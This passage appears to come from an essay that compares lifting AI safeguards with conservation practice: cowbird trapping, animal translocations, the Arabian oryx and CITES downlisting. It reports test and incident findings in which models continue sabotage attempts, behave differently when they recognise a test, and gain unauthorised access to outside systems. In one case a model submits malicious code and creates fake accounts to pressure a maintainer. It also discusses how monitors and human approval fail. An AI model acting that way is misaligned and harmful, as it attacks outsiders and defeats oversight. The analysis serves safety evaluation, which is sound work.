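If removing the traps would raise parasitism from 1 percent to 20 percent, about 37 nests in each group are enough to detect the increase. If removing approval would raise the rate of unauthorised changes from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, each group needs about 78,000 edits. Even that many will be enough only if the edits are independent and the monitor catches every unauthorised change.

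A small trial can also be too reassuring, for the same reason that the first closures in Michigan were hard to interpret. If one edit in ten goes through without approval and the assistant cannot tell which, it has reason to behave as though every edit needs approval. The trial then measures how the assistant behaves when most edits need approval, and the operator must extend the trial to learn how it behaves when none do. A trial can also be too short to reveal problems. Cowbirds took three years to return in large numbers at Fort Hood, and outsiders who would exploit an assistant may take weeks or months to discover that nobody is approving its edits any more.

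### Systems that recognise a test

An AI system may change its behaviour in response to a withdrawal trial, whereas cowbirds do not lay fewer eggs because a biologist is looking for nests. Evaluation awareness is especially damaging to this kind of trial, because a system that detects the trial has also detected that it is still being watched.

Current agents can find out a lot about their surroundings. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, described placing an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a closed computing environment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

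AISI has also tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In November 2025 it found no sabotage by three versions of Anthropic's Claude, but noted that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. The tests might not catch such a model. This seriously limits what good behaviour under safeguards can show, because removing a safeguard could give the model that confidence.

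In April 2026 AISI reported tests of whether newer Claude models would carry on with sabotage attempts. Claude Mythos Preview actively did so 7 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 percent for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7. AISI advised caution about the results, partly because models were becoming more aware of evaluations. Opus 4.7 may have behaved better than the other models, recognised the tests more often, or both.

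One response is to make tests more realistic and check whether models can tell them from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes test runs that the tested models could not reliably distinguish from records of real use. This makes good conduct in the tests more convincing, but a later model may detect differences that earlier ones missed, so evaluators would have to repeat the check for each version.

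A system can also mistake a real environment for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. In these incidents, believing they were in a test made the models more likely to cause harm. Evaluation awareness therefore does not always make a system look better than it is, because its effect depends on whether the system thinks a test calls for caution or thinks nothing in a test can hurt anyone.

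### The July incident and its replays

The UK institute had its own incident in July 2026, while running a cybersecurity exercise in which a model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. On 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Some of the models had acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. In the worst of them, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

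AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general release models, removing an access limit and a filter at the same time. It did this to measure the models' capabilities, and learned something about their conduct by accident. A planned withdrawal trial would have protected outsiders from the start. Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

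In October the institute published a study of why the model had behaved this way, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recreated the original exercise as a simulation, so that no attack could reach a real person. They replayed the exercise with changes, examined the model's reasoning and separately asked the model about the limits of its task.

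Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. But when AISI (2026) told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, the rate of attacks did not fall. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. A model's correct answer to a question about right conduct is therefore weak evidence that it will act accordingly, and criteria for less oversight should not rely on such answers.

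Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they more often wrote that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks.

Suppose that a newer model attacks in 2 of 100 replays and mentions being tested in 60 of them. If both attacks happened among the other 40, the model attacked in 5 percent of the replays where it did not mention a test, compared with 2 percent overall. The 5 percent figure matters most to someone thinking of removing a safeguard, and evaluators who report only the overall rate would leave it out. Even 5 percent might be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

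Järviniemi and colleagues found results similar to Claude's in models from other developers. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model reasons that its surroundings are simulated. This seems right, particularly for Mythos 5, which had poor reasons for thinking so and behaved no better when told otherwise. The Claude models in Anthropic's four incidents had better reason to think so, since their evaluators had told them they were in a simulation. But someone deciding on a clearance wants to know what a system will do, and a system that harms people whenever it wrongly believes they are simulated is dangerous even if the mistake is reasonable.

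Good behaviour is much weaker evidence of safety if the system recognised that it was being tested, because an unsafe system would probably behave well then too. Trials that withdraw a safeguard can therefore show more convincingly that it is still needed than that it is not.

### Safeguards that stay for good

If trials are this hard to interpret, an operator might prefer to skip them and keep the safeguards permanently. Conservation offers a respectable precedent. When the Service delisted Kirtland's warbler in 2019, it acknowledged that the bird would always need management. The Service looked for four things that experts recommend before delisting a conservation-reliant species: partners able to continue the work, a plan, binding agreements and enough money. Managers had invested more than $2.1 million in an account whose income can pay for cowbird control.

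For the black-capped vireo, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service relied less on promises. It considered a worst case in which all management for the species stopped. At least 26 of the 34 populations it assessed would still have a better than even chance of surviving for 50 years, so it concluded that the vireo would be neither endangered nor threatened. It obtained commitments to continue the management anyway. In its *Black-capped Vireo Post-delisting Monitoring Interim Report December 2024*, the Service reported more known vireos than in 2018 and low parasitism in the major populations. These results are encouraging, but they do not test the worst case because management continued.

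Whether an AI system should keep a safeguard permanently depends mainly on what the safeguard costs. Under the rule derived earlier, an operator should lift a safeguard only if the chance that it is still needed is below *C*/(*C* + *L*), where *C* is the saving from lifting it and *L* is the loss if it was still needed. Suppose the loss would be 10,000 units. If keeping logs costs 1 unit, the chance must be below about 1 in 10,000, and no affordable trial is likely to show that. If human approval costs 1,000 units, the chance must be below about 9 percent, which a good trial combined with other evidence might show. Operators should therefore keep cheap safeguards without trying to prove them necessary, and run trials only on expensive ones.

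Another reason to keep monitoring permanently is that its removal is hard to test. An operator can suspend human approval as a trial and use the monitor to measure the result. To suspend the monitor, the operator would need some other way of observing the system, which would itself be a monitor. Biologists could learn what happened to warblers without cowbird traps because searching for nests did not protect the warblers from cowbirds. If an AI system responds to being watched, however, observing it is part of the protection, so an operator can hardly ever cleanly measure what it does when nobody is watching. At AISI, the models lost two safeguards but the institute kept observing them, which is how it discovered the attacks.

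However, permanent safeguards have drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Scott and colleagues warned that if most imperilled species need indefinite management, the total burden will be overwhelming, even though each programme may be affordable. Software that reads logs can cover many AI systems far more cheaply than people can trap cowbirds, but people have to investigate its alarms, and their time is more limited. A permanent safeguard can also fail unnoticed, as Anthropic's disabled filters did for eleven months. In December 2026 AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so a monitor that works well today may miss more misconduct in later models.

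An operator who keeps a safeguard permanently would therefore still have to test it regularly, for instance by planting failures. After the traps closed in Michigan, USGS began working with federal and state officials on a way to monitor cowbirds that would cost less than trapping them. An AI operator who drops an approval step could similarly use part of the savings to check that the remaining monitor works.

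## What happened to animals released into the wild

Closing the cowbird traps took one protection away from warblers that already lived in the wild, while a captive animal loses its food supply, fence and vet all at once when it is released. Conservationists have released captive animals, or moved wild ones to new places, many thousands of times. The results are the closest thing conservation has to a record of how animals that did well under care cope without it.

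Biologists use the term translocation both for releasing captive-born animals and for moving wild animals to a new place. The wild animals are a useful comparison for the captive-born ones because they also face unfamiliar surroundings but have fed and defended themselves before.

### How often releases succeed

*Translocation as a species conservation tool* (Griffith, Scott and colleagues, 1989) surveys releases of native birds and mammals in North America, Hawaii, Australia and New Zealand between 1973 and 1986. *An assessment of the published results of animal relocations* (Fischer and Lindenmayer, 2000) reviews 180 case studies from scientific journals. In 2008, Kristen Jule and two colleagues counted surviving carnivores instead of successful projects, as Jule explains in *Revisiting the effects of captive experience on reintroduction survival in carnivores*, published in Current Conservation.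 Of two newer reviews, *Lessons from a century of conservation translocations* (Morris, Brook and colleagues) covers 514 translocations of land vertebrates since 1895, and *Evaluating the performance of conservation translocations in large carnivores across the world* (Thomas, van der Merwe and colleagues, 2023) covers 297 animals.

| Review | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues | A self-sustaining population | 86 percent for game species, 46 percent for threatened, endangered or sensitive ones |
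| Fischer and Lindenmayer | A self-sustaining population | 26 percent |
| Jule's review, in Current Conservation | The animal survived | 32 percent of captive-born carnivores, 52 percent of wild-caught ones |
| Morris and colleagues | Survival, breeding or growth that looked promising for the species | 72 percent of the 257 cases with a clear outcome and enough data |
| Thomas and colleagues | The animal was alive in the wild after six months | 66 percent overall, 64 percent of captive-born animals |

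These rates measure different things. A bear that survives for six months counts as a success in the last row even if it never breeds. Observers saw only 37 percent of those carnivores mating, raising young or, in solitary species, associating with the opposite sex. The first two reviews used a stricter standard, a self-sustaining population, but Morris and colleagues point out that neither stated how to judge whether a population met it.

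Captive-born carnivores seem to survive better than they used to. Their survival rate in the newer review is twice the one Jule found, but that review covers only large species and draws partly on unpublished data that project staff chose to share.

### Unknown outcomes and generous grades

Many projects never report a clear result. Fischer and Lindenmayer found that 26 percent of reintroductions were known to have succeeded and 47 percent had an uncertain outcome when the case studies were published, so the true success rate could be between 26 and 73 percent. A 2019 review by Bubac and colleagues, summarised in *Recruitment of Captive‐Reared Florida Grasshopper Sparrows After Translocation*, found that 54 percent of published projects established their animals, 21 percent failed and 25 percent had unknown outcomes. Excluding the unknown cases raises the success rate to 72 percent.

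The 72 percent in the table has a similar weakness. Morris and colleagues left out translocations whose outcomes were unclear or whose managers called them "partially successful". Clear successes made up 45 percent of all 514 translocations.

Some ratings were probably also too generous because project staff rated their own work. These ratings came from a series of reports by IUCN, the publisher of the Red List. Among the cases in those reports with a clear rating, 109 were successes and 9 were failures, a success rate of 92 percent. The rate was 61 percent for cases that appeared only in journals, where the reviewers inferred most of the ratings from the published descriptions. Other differences between the projects may explain part of the gap.

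Published cases are a biased sample too. In New Zealand, researchers tracked down all 74 translocations of reptiles and amphibians made over 25 years, published or not. The published outcomes implied a success rate of 42 percent, but the rate for all 74 was 8 percent. Most of the unpublished projects had never reached a clear result, and few were outright failures.

The standard for calling a release successful may also change over time. Morris and colleagues found that the reported success rate rose from about 50 percent in the early 1980s to about 75 percent, with no matching improvement in how fast the released populations grew. Managers may have become more skilful, or they may have become more lenient in judging results. Recent populations have also had less time to grow, so the data cannot settle which explanation is right. Releases of captive-bred animals were reported as successful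 slightly more often than releases of wild-caught ones (76 percent against 70), even though the captive-bred populations shrank on average while the wild-caught ones grew. The reviewers suspect that people who have put years into captive breeding judge the results leniently.

Even an honest judgement of whether a release programme succeeded can go out of date. In *Avian and Mammalian Translocations* (1996), Wolf, Griffith and colleagues reassessed the programmes in the 1987 survey six years later. About 38 percent had changed category, for example from declining to self-sustaining, but the overall success rate had only risen from 66 to 67 percent because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

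### Why releases fail

Captive animals do not need some of the skills that they would need in the wild. Jule named a lack of hunting skill and of fear of people as major disadvantages for captive-born carnivores. People caused more than half of the deaths in that review, mostly by shooting the animals or hitting them with cars, according to Mongabay's *Two thirds of carnivores die when reintroduced into the wild* (2008). Missing skills cannot fully explain the deaths, since almost half of the wild-caught carnivores also died. But Conservation Evidence lists controlled studies in which captive-bred swift foxes and European otters survived less well than wild-born animals.

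Some projects release too few animals. If each animal has a 32 percent chance of surviving, a group of six will leave about two survivors on average, with a 10 percent chance of leaving none. With 30 animals, the chance that none survives is practically zero. Morris and colleagues found that success rose with the number released but levelled off above roughly 20 to 50. They also found that projects were releasing no more animals than they had a century earlier.

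In other cases the original threat is still there. Fischer and Lindenmayer found that reintroductions went better when managers had removed the cause of the decline. Releases in Australia and New Zealand fail more often than elsewhere, probably because introduced predators such as foxes and cats are hard to clear from a site.

When monitoring stops early, a failure can be mistaken for a success. On the Swedish island of Utklippan, a release of green toads in 1994 probably saved a population in which nobody could find any males. By 2017 there were more than 1,500 adults. *Genomic insights into fragmentation and translocation in European green toads* reports that the 2025 census found 550. Anyone who stopped counting in 2017 would have recorded the release as a success and missed the decline.

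### The Arabian oryx

The Arabian oryx is a white desert antelope. Poachers took the last wild ones in Oman in 1972, but zoos had been breeding the species since the early 1960s, and Oman's ruler, Sultan Qaboos, wanted it back. *Arabian oryx reintroduction in Oman* (Spalton, Lawrence and Brend, 1999) describes what followed.

The first captive-bred oryx reached the central desert in 1980 and spent two years in enclosures. On 31 January 1982 staff released ten of them. Bedouin rangers knew each animal by name and watched the herd every day, and staff put out food and water. After rain the oryx left to graze, but when drought set in they came back to the feeding site and stayed for two years. They left it for good in June 1986, when there were 31 of them.

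By April 1990 more than 100 oryx were living without extra food or water. Staff did not feed them during the drought that followed. Some of the youngest and oldest died, but the population survived and grew again when the rain returned. By October 1995 it numbered about 280. The project had met all 13 criteria that one group of specialists proposed for reintroductions, and a 1994 review had counted it among 16 successes out of 145 reintroduction projects. Also in 1994, UNESCO put the Arabian Oryx Sanctuary on its World Heritage List.

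In February 1996 poachers in trucks chased down a herd and took two calves. They wanted live animals for private collections abroad. Population counts did not reveal the problem at first. Births still outnumbered thefts, and the population peaked at just over 400 in October 1996, after at least 27 known losses. Rangers knew about the poaching from tracks in the sand, but they had three mobile patrols for almost 16,000 square kilometres and usually arrived a day or more late. By December 1997 they had confirmed 62 cases. They discovered only about a third of cases, so the true number was probably nearer 190.

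The poachers increasingly took females. In March 1998 there were an estimated 310 oryx, fewer than a third of them female. By September there were 138, including 28 females, and staff had begun to bring survivors back into captivity to save a breeding herd.

The decline continued. By 2007 the sanctuary held 65 oryx, with about four breeding pairs, according to UN News' *Oman sanctuary first site to be removed from UNESCO’s World Heritage List*. After Oman decided to cut the protected area by 90 percent, the World Heritage Committee removed the sanctuary from the World Heritage List, the first site it had ever removed. In its decision, *Arabian Oryx Sanctuary (Oman) (N 654)* (2007), the committee also regretted Oman's plans to look for oil and gas inside the original boundaries.

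The oryx themselves had done well, learning to find grazing, breeding well and surviving a drought unaided. Before the release, a feasibility study had concluded that the hunting threat was gone, and years without poaching seemed to confirm it. Spalton and colleagues do not call that conclusion wrong, but they suggest that the threat "lay dormant" until there was a large wild herd worth stealing from. If so, the project's success helped to bring the threat back. Five years of monitoring, the American minimum, would have ended in 1987, nine years before the poaching resumed.

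Oman then fenced a reserve of 2,824 square kilometres, posted a security force and released about 60 oryx there in early 2011 (IUCN, *The re-introduction of Arabian oryx to the Al Wusta Wildlife Reserve*, 2011). The fence keeps poachers out, but it can also stop oryx from walking to wherever rain has fallen, which is how they survive drought. Many oryx died in a similarly fenced reserve in Saudi Arabia when they could not reach places where it had rained.

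Staff rated the Omani project "Successful" in that report, citing renewed growth and the species' move to "vulnerable" on the Red List. The project's aim in 1982 had been a free-ranging herd in open desert. *Fall, resurrection and uncertainty* (2015), published in *Oryx*, gave a less favorable assessment, noting that most of the sites behind the new ranking had needed fences. Oman's wild population has since recovered to more than 600, according to the Oman Observer's *Return of the white jewel* (2026), though this recovery differs from the one people celebrated in 1996.

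### Does gradual release help?

Oman used a soft release, in which the animals spend time in an enclosure at the site before staff open the gate, and staff may go on feeding them afterward. In a hard release, staff let the animals go without this transition. Among the large carnivores that Thomas and colleagues followed, 82 percent survived six months after a soft release, compared with 60 percent after a hard one. The release method may not explain this difference, because nobody assigned the animals to a method at random, and a project that can afford enclosures can probably also afford better sites and more rangers.

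Studies that tried both soft and hard release are a better guide. *What is better for animal conservation translocation programs* (Resende, Viana-Junior and colleagues, 2021) combined 17 of them. Soft release did better by 0.44 standard deviations, which the paper describes as about 40 percent better. About half of the comparisons measured how far the animals moved, on the theory that those that stay near the site are settling in, so the figure doesn't mean that 40 percent more animals survived. Land reptiles accounted for most of the advantage, and the two methods did about equally well for birds and mammals. Morris and colleagues also found little difference in success rates, and in their data populations grew faster after hard releases.

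Holding animals in a pen before release can also harm them. Resende and colleagues attribute some failed soft releases to the stress of captivity, which left the animals less able to adapt.

Training before release addresses missing skills more directly than a pen at the release site, which gives a young fox time to calm down but doesn't teach it to avoid roads. Staff may teach animals to recognise predators, find food or fly well. Comparisons of released animals with wild ones of the same species suggest that a more varied and demanding life in captivity improves their chances.

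### From testing to open use

An AI system that moves from testing to open use can fail for some of the same reasons. A coding assistant that developers have tried only on tidy projects has never had to deal with contradictory instructions, broken tools or a user who wants it to do damage. Its good record is not evidence that it can handle them, just as a zoo fox's good health is not evidence that it can avoid traffic. One difference is that captivity can weaken an animal's abilities, whereas an approval step does not change a finished model unless its developers keep training it.

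The lesson that applies best to AI systems is that a threat can be inactive at first and return later, because an assistant becomes a more attractive target as more people use it. Few criminals will study an assistant that 50 companies use, but if 50,000 use it, criminals may be able to make money by hiding instructions in public code. An operator who judged the danger from the early period would repeat the mistake made in Oman, on evidence as good as there was there.

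Releasing too few animals is a cause of failure with no real counterpart in AI. Software doesn't need mates to survive, and releasing more copies of a faulty system only multiplies the harm. AI also poses a problem that the oryx did not. No oryx behaved well in its pen in order to be released, but an AI system that recognises a test might do something similar.

In Jule's review, wild-caught carnivores survived more often than captive-born ones, which suggests that some experience of independence helped. Even so, 48 percent of the wild-caught animals died in the new place. Likewise, an AI system's record from real use should count for more than its record from tests, but a record from one kind of real use should not by itself clear the system for another.

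### Failures without a total

No review of AI systems gives a table like the one for translocations. Despite their faults, the animal reviews report how many releases there were and how many succeeded. Public records of AI failures leave out the successes, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

Two laws require companies to add to those records. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident to national authorities, ten days if someone has died, and two days for the most serious disruptions of critical infrastructure. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. In practice, this duty won't apply until the Act's high-risk rules do,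 in December 2027 at the earliest. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers four kinds of incident:

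- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office is to publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027.

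These definitions mostly leave out near misses. In the UK institute's July exercise, Claude Mythos 5 acted against real outsiders, but California's definition probably would not have covered the incident because nobody was hurt and the model deceived strangers rather than Anthropic. Someone deciding on a clearance would still want to hear about it, for the same reason that a stolen calf mattered while the herd was still growing.

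Public databases cover a wider range of incidents. Editors of the AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, collect cases that the public submits, mostly from the news. The OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that scans news stories automatically. Both depend on journalists finding out about a failure, so one that a company catches and fixes internally will rarely appear. Entries also often lack the details an operator would need most, such as which version of the system was running and which safeguards were on.

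Above all, neither the laws nor the databases record how often people used the systems without trouble. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

Suppose reports of AI agents deleting users' data rise from 100 one year to 300 the next. If use grew sixfold and people reported the same share of failures, the failure rate halved. If use only doubled, with the same share reported, the rate rose by half. If use doubled and press interest also doubled the share reported, the rate fell by a quarter. The reports can therefore show that a kind of failure happens, but not whether it is becoming rarer.

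Reporting on AI is also biased in the opposite direction from reporting on conservation. Managers of translocations tend to publish what worked, so the published success rates are too high. News about AI is largely about what went wrong, and incident databases don't record the millions of uneventful tasks. A reader might conclude from the incident databases alone that no system deserves less oversight, or from company announcements alone that every system does.

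Developers hold much of the missing information, because their logs record how many tasks a system has done, but a raw total would not be enough. Anthropic's search of about 481 million records found nothing as serious as its four known incidents. This does not establish a tiny failure rate, because a record is not the same as a task, and in most records the model presumably had no route into anyone else's network. The useful total for a clearance is the number of chances a given version, with given safeguards, had to cause a serious incident. Road safety statisticians settled on deaths per 100 million miles because almost every mile offers a chance to crash, but nobody has yet agreed on an equivalent unit for AI agents.

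## Lifting protection in stages, by place and by use

Conservation law usually lifts protection in stages, whereas a captive animal loses it suddenly on release. Officials can lower a species' protection by one grade, lift it in only one region, or permit one use while still forbidding others. Anyone who runs an AI system could reduce oversight in the same ways. Companies that sell coding agents, which write and run software with little help, have begun to do so.

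### One grade at a time

In American law, the intermediate grade is "threatened". The Congressional Research Service's *The Gray Wolf Under the Endangered Species Act (ESA)* (2020) explains that the Act's prohibitions cover endangered species and that officials may extend them to threatened ones. A rule tailored to a threatened bird could, for example, still forbid shooting it but allow logging near its nests. Before the July 2026 rule, many threatened species automatically got full protection. Downlisting a species to that status changed little besides its label, so good population counts afterwards were no evidence that it could manage with less protection. The new rule may make the threatened grade more of a halfway stage.

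CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, requires an intermediate step before a species loses its protection. The treaty's Appendix I lists species threatened with extinction and bans nearly all commercial trade in them between countries. Appendix II covers species that unregulated trade could endanger, and countries may export these with permits. *Resolution Conf. 9.24 (Rev. CoP16)* requires member countries to move a species from Appendix I to Appendix II and monitor the effect of trade for "at least two intervals between meetings" before they can leave it unlisted. The four meetings from 2016 to 2025 were three years apart on average, so two intervals last about six years.

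To move down to Appendix II, a species must no longer meet the biological criteria for Appendix I. Normally one of these safeguards must also be in place:

- nobody wants to trade in the species, and the move is unlikely to stimulate trade in other Appendix I species or make them harder to protect
- demand is likely, but the members are satisfied with management and enforcement in the countries where the species lives
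- the proposal includes an export quota or another special measure, with effective enforcement

A quota set for a limited period falls to zero when the period ends unless the members set a new one. An exporting country therefore has to make its case again, whereas American officials have to act to restore protection. If a country breaks the conditions of its quota, a committee may recommend that other members suspend trade with it, or ask for a proposal to return the population to Appendix I. CITES kept these review procedures in a later revision.

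Lifting protection in stages seems to have gone well for the vicuña, a wild relative of the llama that can be shorn for its valuable wool and released. When Argentina proposed moving the vicuñas of Salta province to Appendix II, one neighbouring province had been shearing live vicuñas for 20 years and another for more than 15, with no evident problems. The members agreed. An absence of evident problems is weaker evidence than a measured result, but live shearing also gives local people a reason to keep the animals alive.

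### The ivory sale

Ivory is the disputed case. CITES banned the international ivory trade in 1989. By 2007 the elephants of Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe were in Appendix II, and CITES members let those four governments sell stockpiled ivory to China and Japan. For nine years, the members also barred further proposals to trade ivory from those populations. The sale took place in November 2008.

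Supporters of legal trade hoped that it would displace smuggling. Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, concluded that it probably increased smuggling instead. Their main measure was the share of dead elephants found by rangers that had been killed by poachers. NBER's summary of the paper, *Did a Legal Ivory Sale Increase Smuggling and Poaching?* (2016), gives an estimated 66 percent increase in illegal ivory production after the sale. Seizures of ivory leaving African countries rose from 4.8 to 8.4 per country per year. Hsiang and Sekar suggested that legal ivory had reduced the stigma of buying ivory, made smuggled ivory harder to detect, or both.

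The specialists who advise CITES on elephant monitoring rejected this in *A statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (CITES, 2016). By their analysis, poaching began to rise in 2006 and climbed steadily until 2011, except for a dip in 2009, just after the sale. They also pointed out that the financial crisis and a fall in shipping costs came at about the same time, and that rhino poaching rose too, although there had been no sale of rhino horn.

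They also objected that Hsiang and Sekar had given every site equal weight, however few carcasses it had. Suppose rangers find two dead elephants at one site, one of them poached, and 100 at another, 20 of them poached. The average of the two sites' poaching rates is 35 percent, but the rate for all 102 elephants is about 21 percent. If poachers had killed both elephants at the small site, the average would be 60 percent and the overall rate only about 22 percent. According to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, 24 of the 77 sites averaged fewer than three carcasses, and the result disappeared when another researcher weighted the sites by their number of carcasses.

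Hsiang and Sekar replied that a separate re-analysis contained coding and statistical errors. The World Bank's *Weekly links September 30* quotes their claim that the result held at sites with many carcasses after they corrected the errors. They also said they had never called the sale the only cause.

Uneven counts make a simple average noisy but don't necessarily bias it, so the weighting argument is not decisive. The timing is a more serious problem for Hsiang and Sekar. According to the advisers, Hsiang and Sekar's analysis treated all of 2008 as after the sale, which happened in November. Poachers might have anticipated the sale, which the members had approved the year before, but that is different from the claim that legal ivory in the shops caused the increase. The advisers also had some stake in the question, since they serve the organisation that approved the sale.

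The sale affected the whole ivory market at once, so nobody had a comparison group like the vireos on the east side of Fort Hood. In 2025 Namibia asked to sell its stored ivory, with support from Botswana, Japan and China (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). According to the International Fund for Animal Welfare, a campaign group, 79 percent of the vote was against the request.

An operator who loosens a safeguard on some AI agents could cause the kind of trouble Hsiang and Sekar describe. If no agent may publish code without approval, a monitor can treat every unapproved publication as suspicious. Once some agents may publish without approval, the monitor has to work out which ones, and misconduct by the rest becomes easier to miss. The operator could at least measure this effect by first loosening the safeguard for a random half of the teams.

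A staged procedure can also stall at the first stage. In December 2025 CITES members opposed moving the peregrine falcon to Appendix II, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 3 December 2025* (2025). TRAFFIC, an organisation that monitors the wildlife trade, complained that opponents had ignored evidence of the falcon's recovery. Iran Daily's *Iran presses to block down‑listing of peregrine falcon at CITES CoP20* reported that Iran had argued the move would "normalize trade". The proposal would have set the export quota at zero, so the immediate risk would have been small. Opponents were probably more worried about the next stage, and people will resist even a cautious first stage if they expect to have no real chance of refusing the second.

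### One population at a time

The Endangered Species Act counts a "distinct population segment" as a species, so officials can delist a population that has recovered and keep others on the list. A 1996 policy requires the population to be discrete, meaning separate from others of its kind, and significant to the species as a whole.

The main legal objection is that animals outside the healthy population could lose their protection although nobody has shown that they no longer need it. Once officials have drawn a line around the healthy population, the remaining animals may be too few or too scattered to count as a distinct population themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service, two federal courts in a dispute over wolves faulted the Fish and Wildlife Service for easing protection over large areas without applying the five factors to wolves outside the recovered core.

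CITES discourages its members from listing populations of the same species differently, because this makes enforcement harder, and advises that they should not normally list some populations and leave the others unregulated. Four African countries unsuccessfully proposed something close to this in 2025, asking to remove the giraffes of eight southern African countries from Appendix II. IFAW objected that the proposal went against the treaty's advice. Its Africa director also warned that traders could pass off parts from more threatened giraffes as legal, the Mail & Guardian reported. A customs officer could hardly tell from a piece of carved bone which country the giraffe came from.

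Namibia's white rhinos left Appendix I in 2022 on much narrower terms, which the UK Government (2024) sets out in a list of treaty amendments. The change permits international trade only in live animals, and only for conservation in the wild within the species' natural and historical range in Africa. Appendix I still applies to everything else, including horn. Customs officers can enforce this easily because live rhinos and horn look completely different.

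### What a clearance covers

A clearance for an AI system could follow the rhino rule by naming what it permits and leaving everything else under the old safeguard. For the coding assistant, it should specify at least:

- the version, including the model and its standing instructions
- the tools, for example editing files and running tests, but not installing software or using the internet
- the use, such as work on the company's private test projects
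- the users, such as the company's own trained engineers

Feng, McDonald and Zhang make a similar proposal in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). An outside body would test an agent and issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level of autonomy at which the agent may work, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. At the lowest level the user directs everything, and at the highest the user can only watch the agent or switch it off. The certificate would establish how far the agent involves its user, but the operator would need separate evidence that the agent is safe at that level.

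The objection about laundered giraffe parts applies here too. If a live product automatically copies code from the test projects, an unapproved edit could reach customers within minutes. Engineers in a hurry might also move ordinary work into a test project to avoid the approval step. The operator needs access limits to enforce the boundary and logs that record which version made each edit. If a monitor cannot tell cleared and uncleared versions apart, the operator should keep the safeguard on both. CITES likewise regulates trade in some species only because officers cannot distinguish them from protected ones.

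Operators also have to assess the uses they leave out. Suppose the assistant makes 90,000 edits a month in test projects, 9 of them unauthorised, and 10,000 in live products, 10 of them unauthorised. The overall rate is 19 in 100,000, but the rate in live products is 100 in 100,000, more than five times as high. An operator who used the overall rate to reduce oversight in both would repeat the mistake the courts faulted the Service for.

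### When approval lapses by habit

Many people already let coding agents act with fewer approvals, often without anyone deciding that the agent had earned it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without manual approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share rose to more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

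Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching and stepping in. It argues that a rule requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. This is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence that users are watching for danger. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more help.

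Many users seem to approve requests by reflex. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of its command-line version had written rules that let commands run without asking, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

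A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, because most commands are harmless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak similarly write that people using the coding tool Cursor stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

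Such a low catch rate changes how to interpret an approval record. In the earlier example, approvers refused 20 unauthorised changes and missed one. If those 20 refusals were only 13.6 percent of the unauthorised changes, the approvers would have missed about 127.

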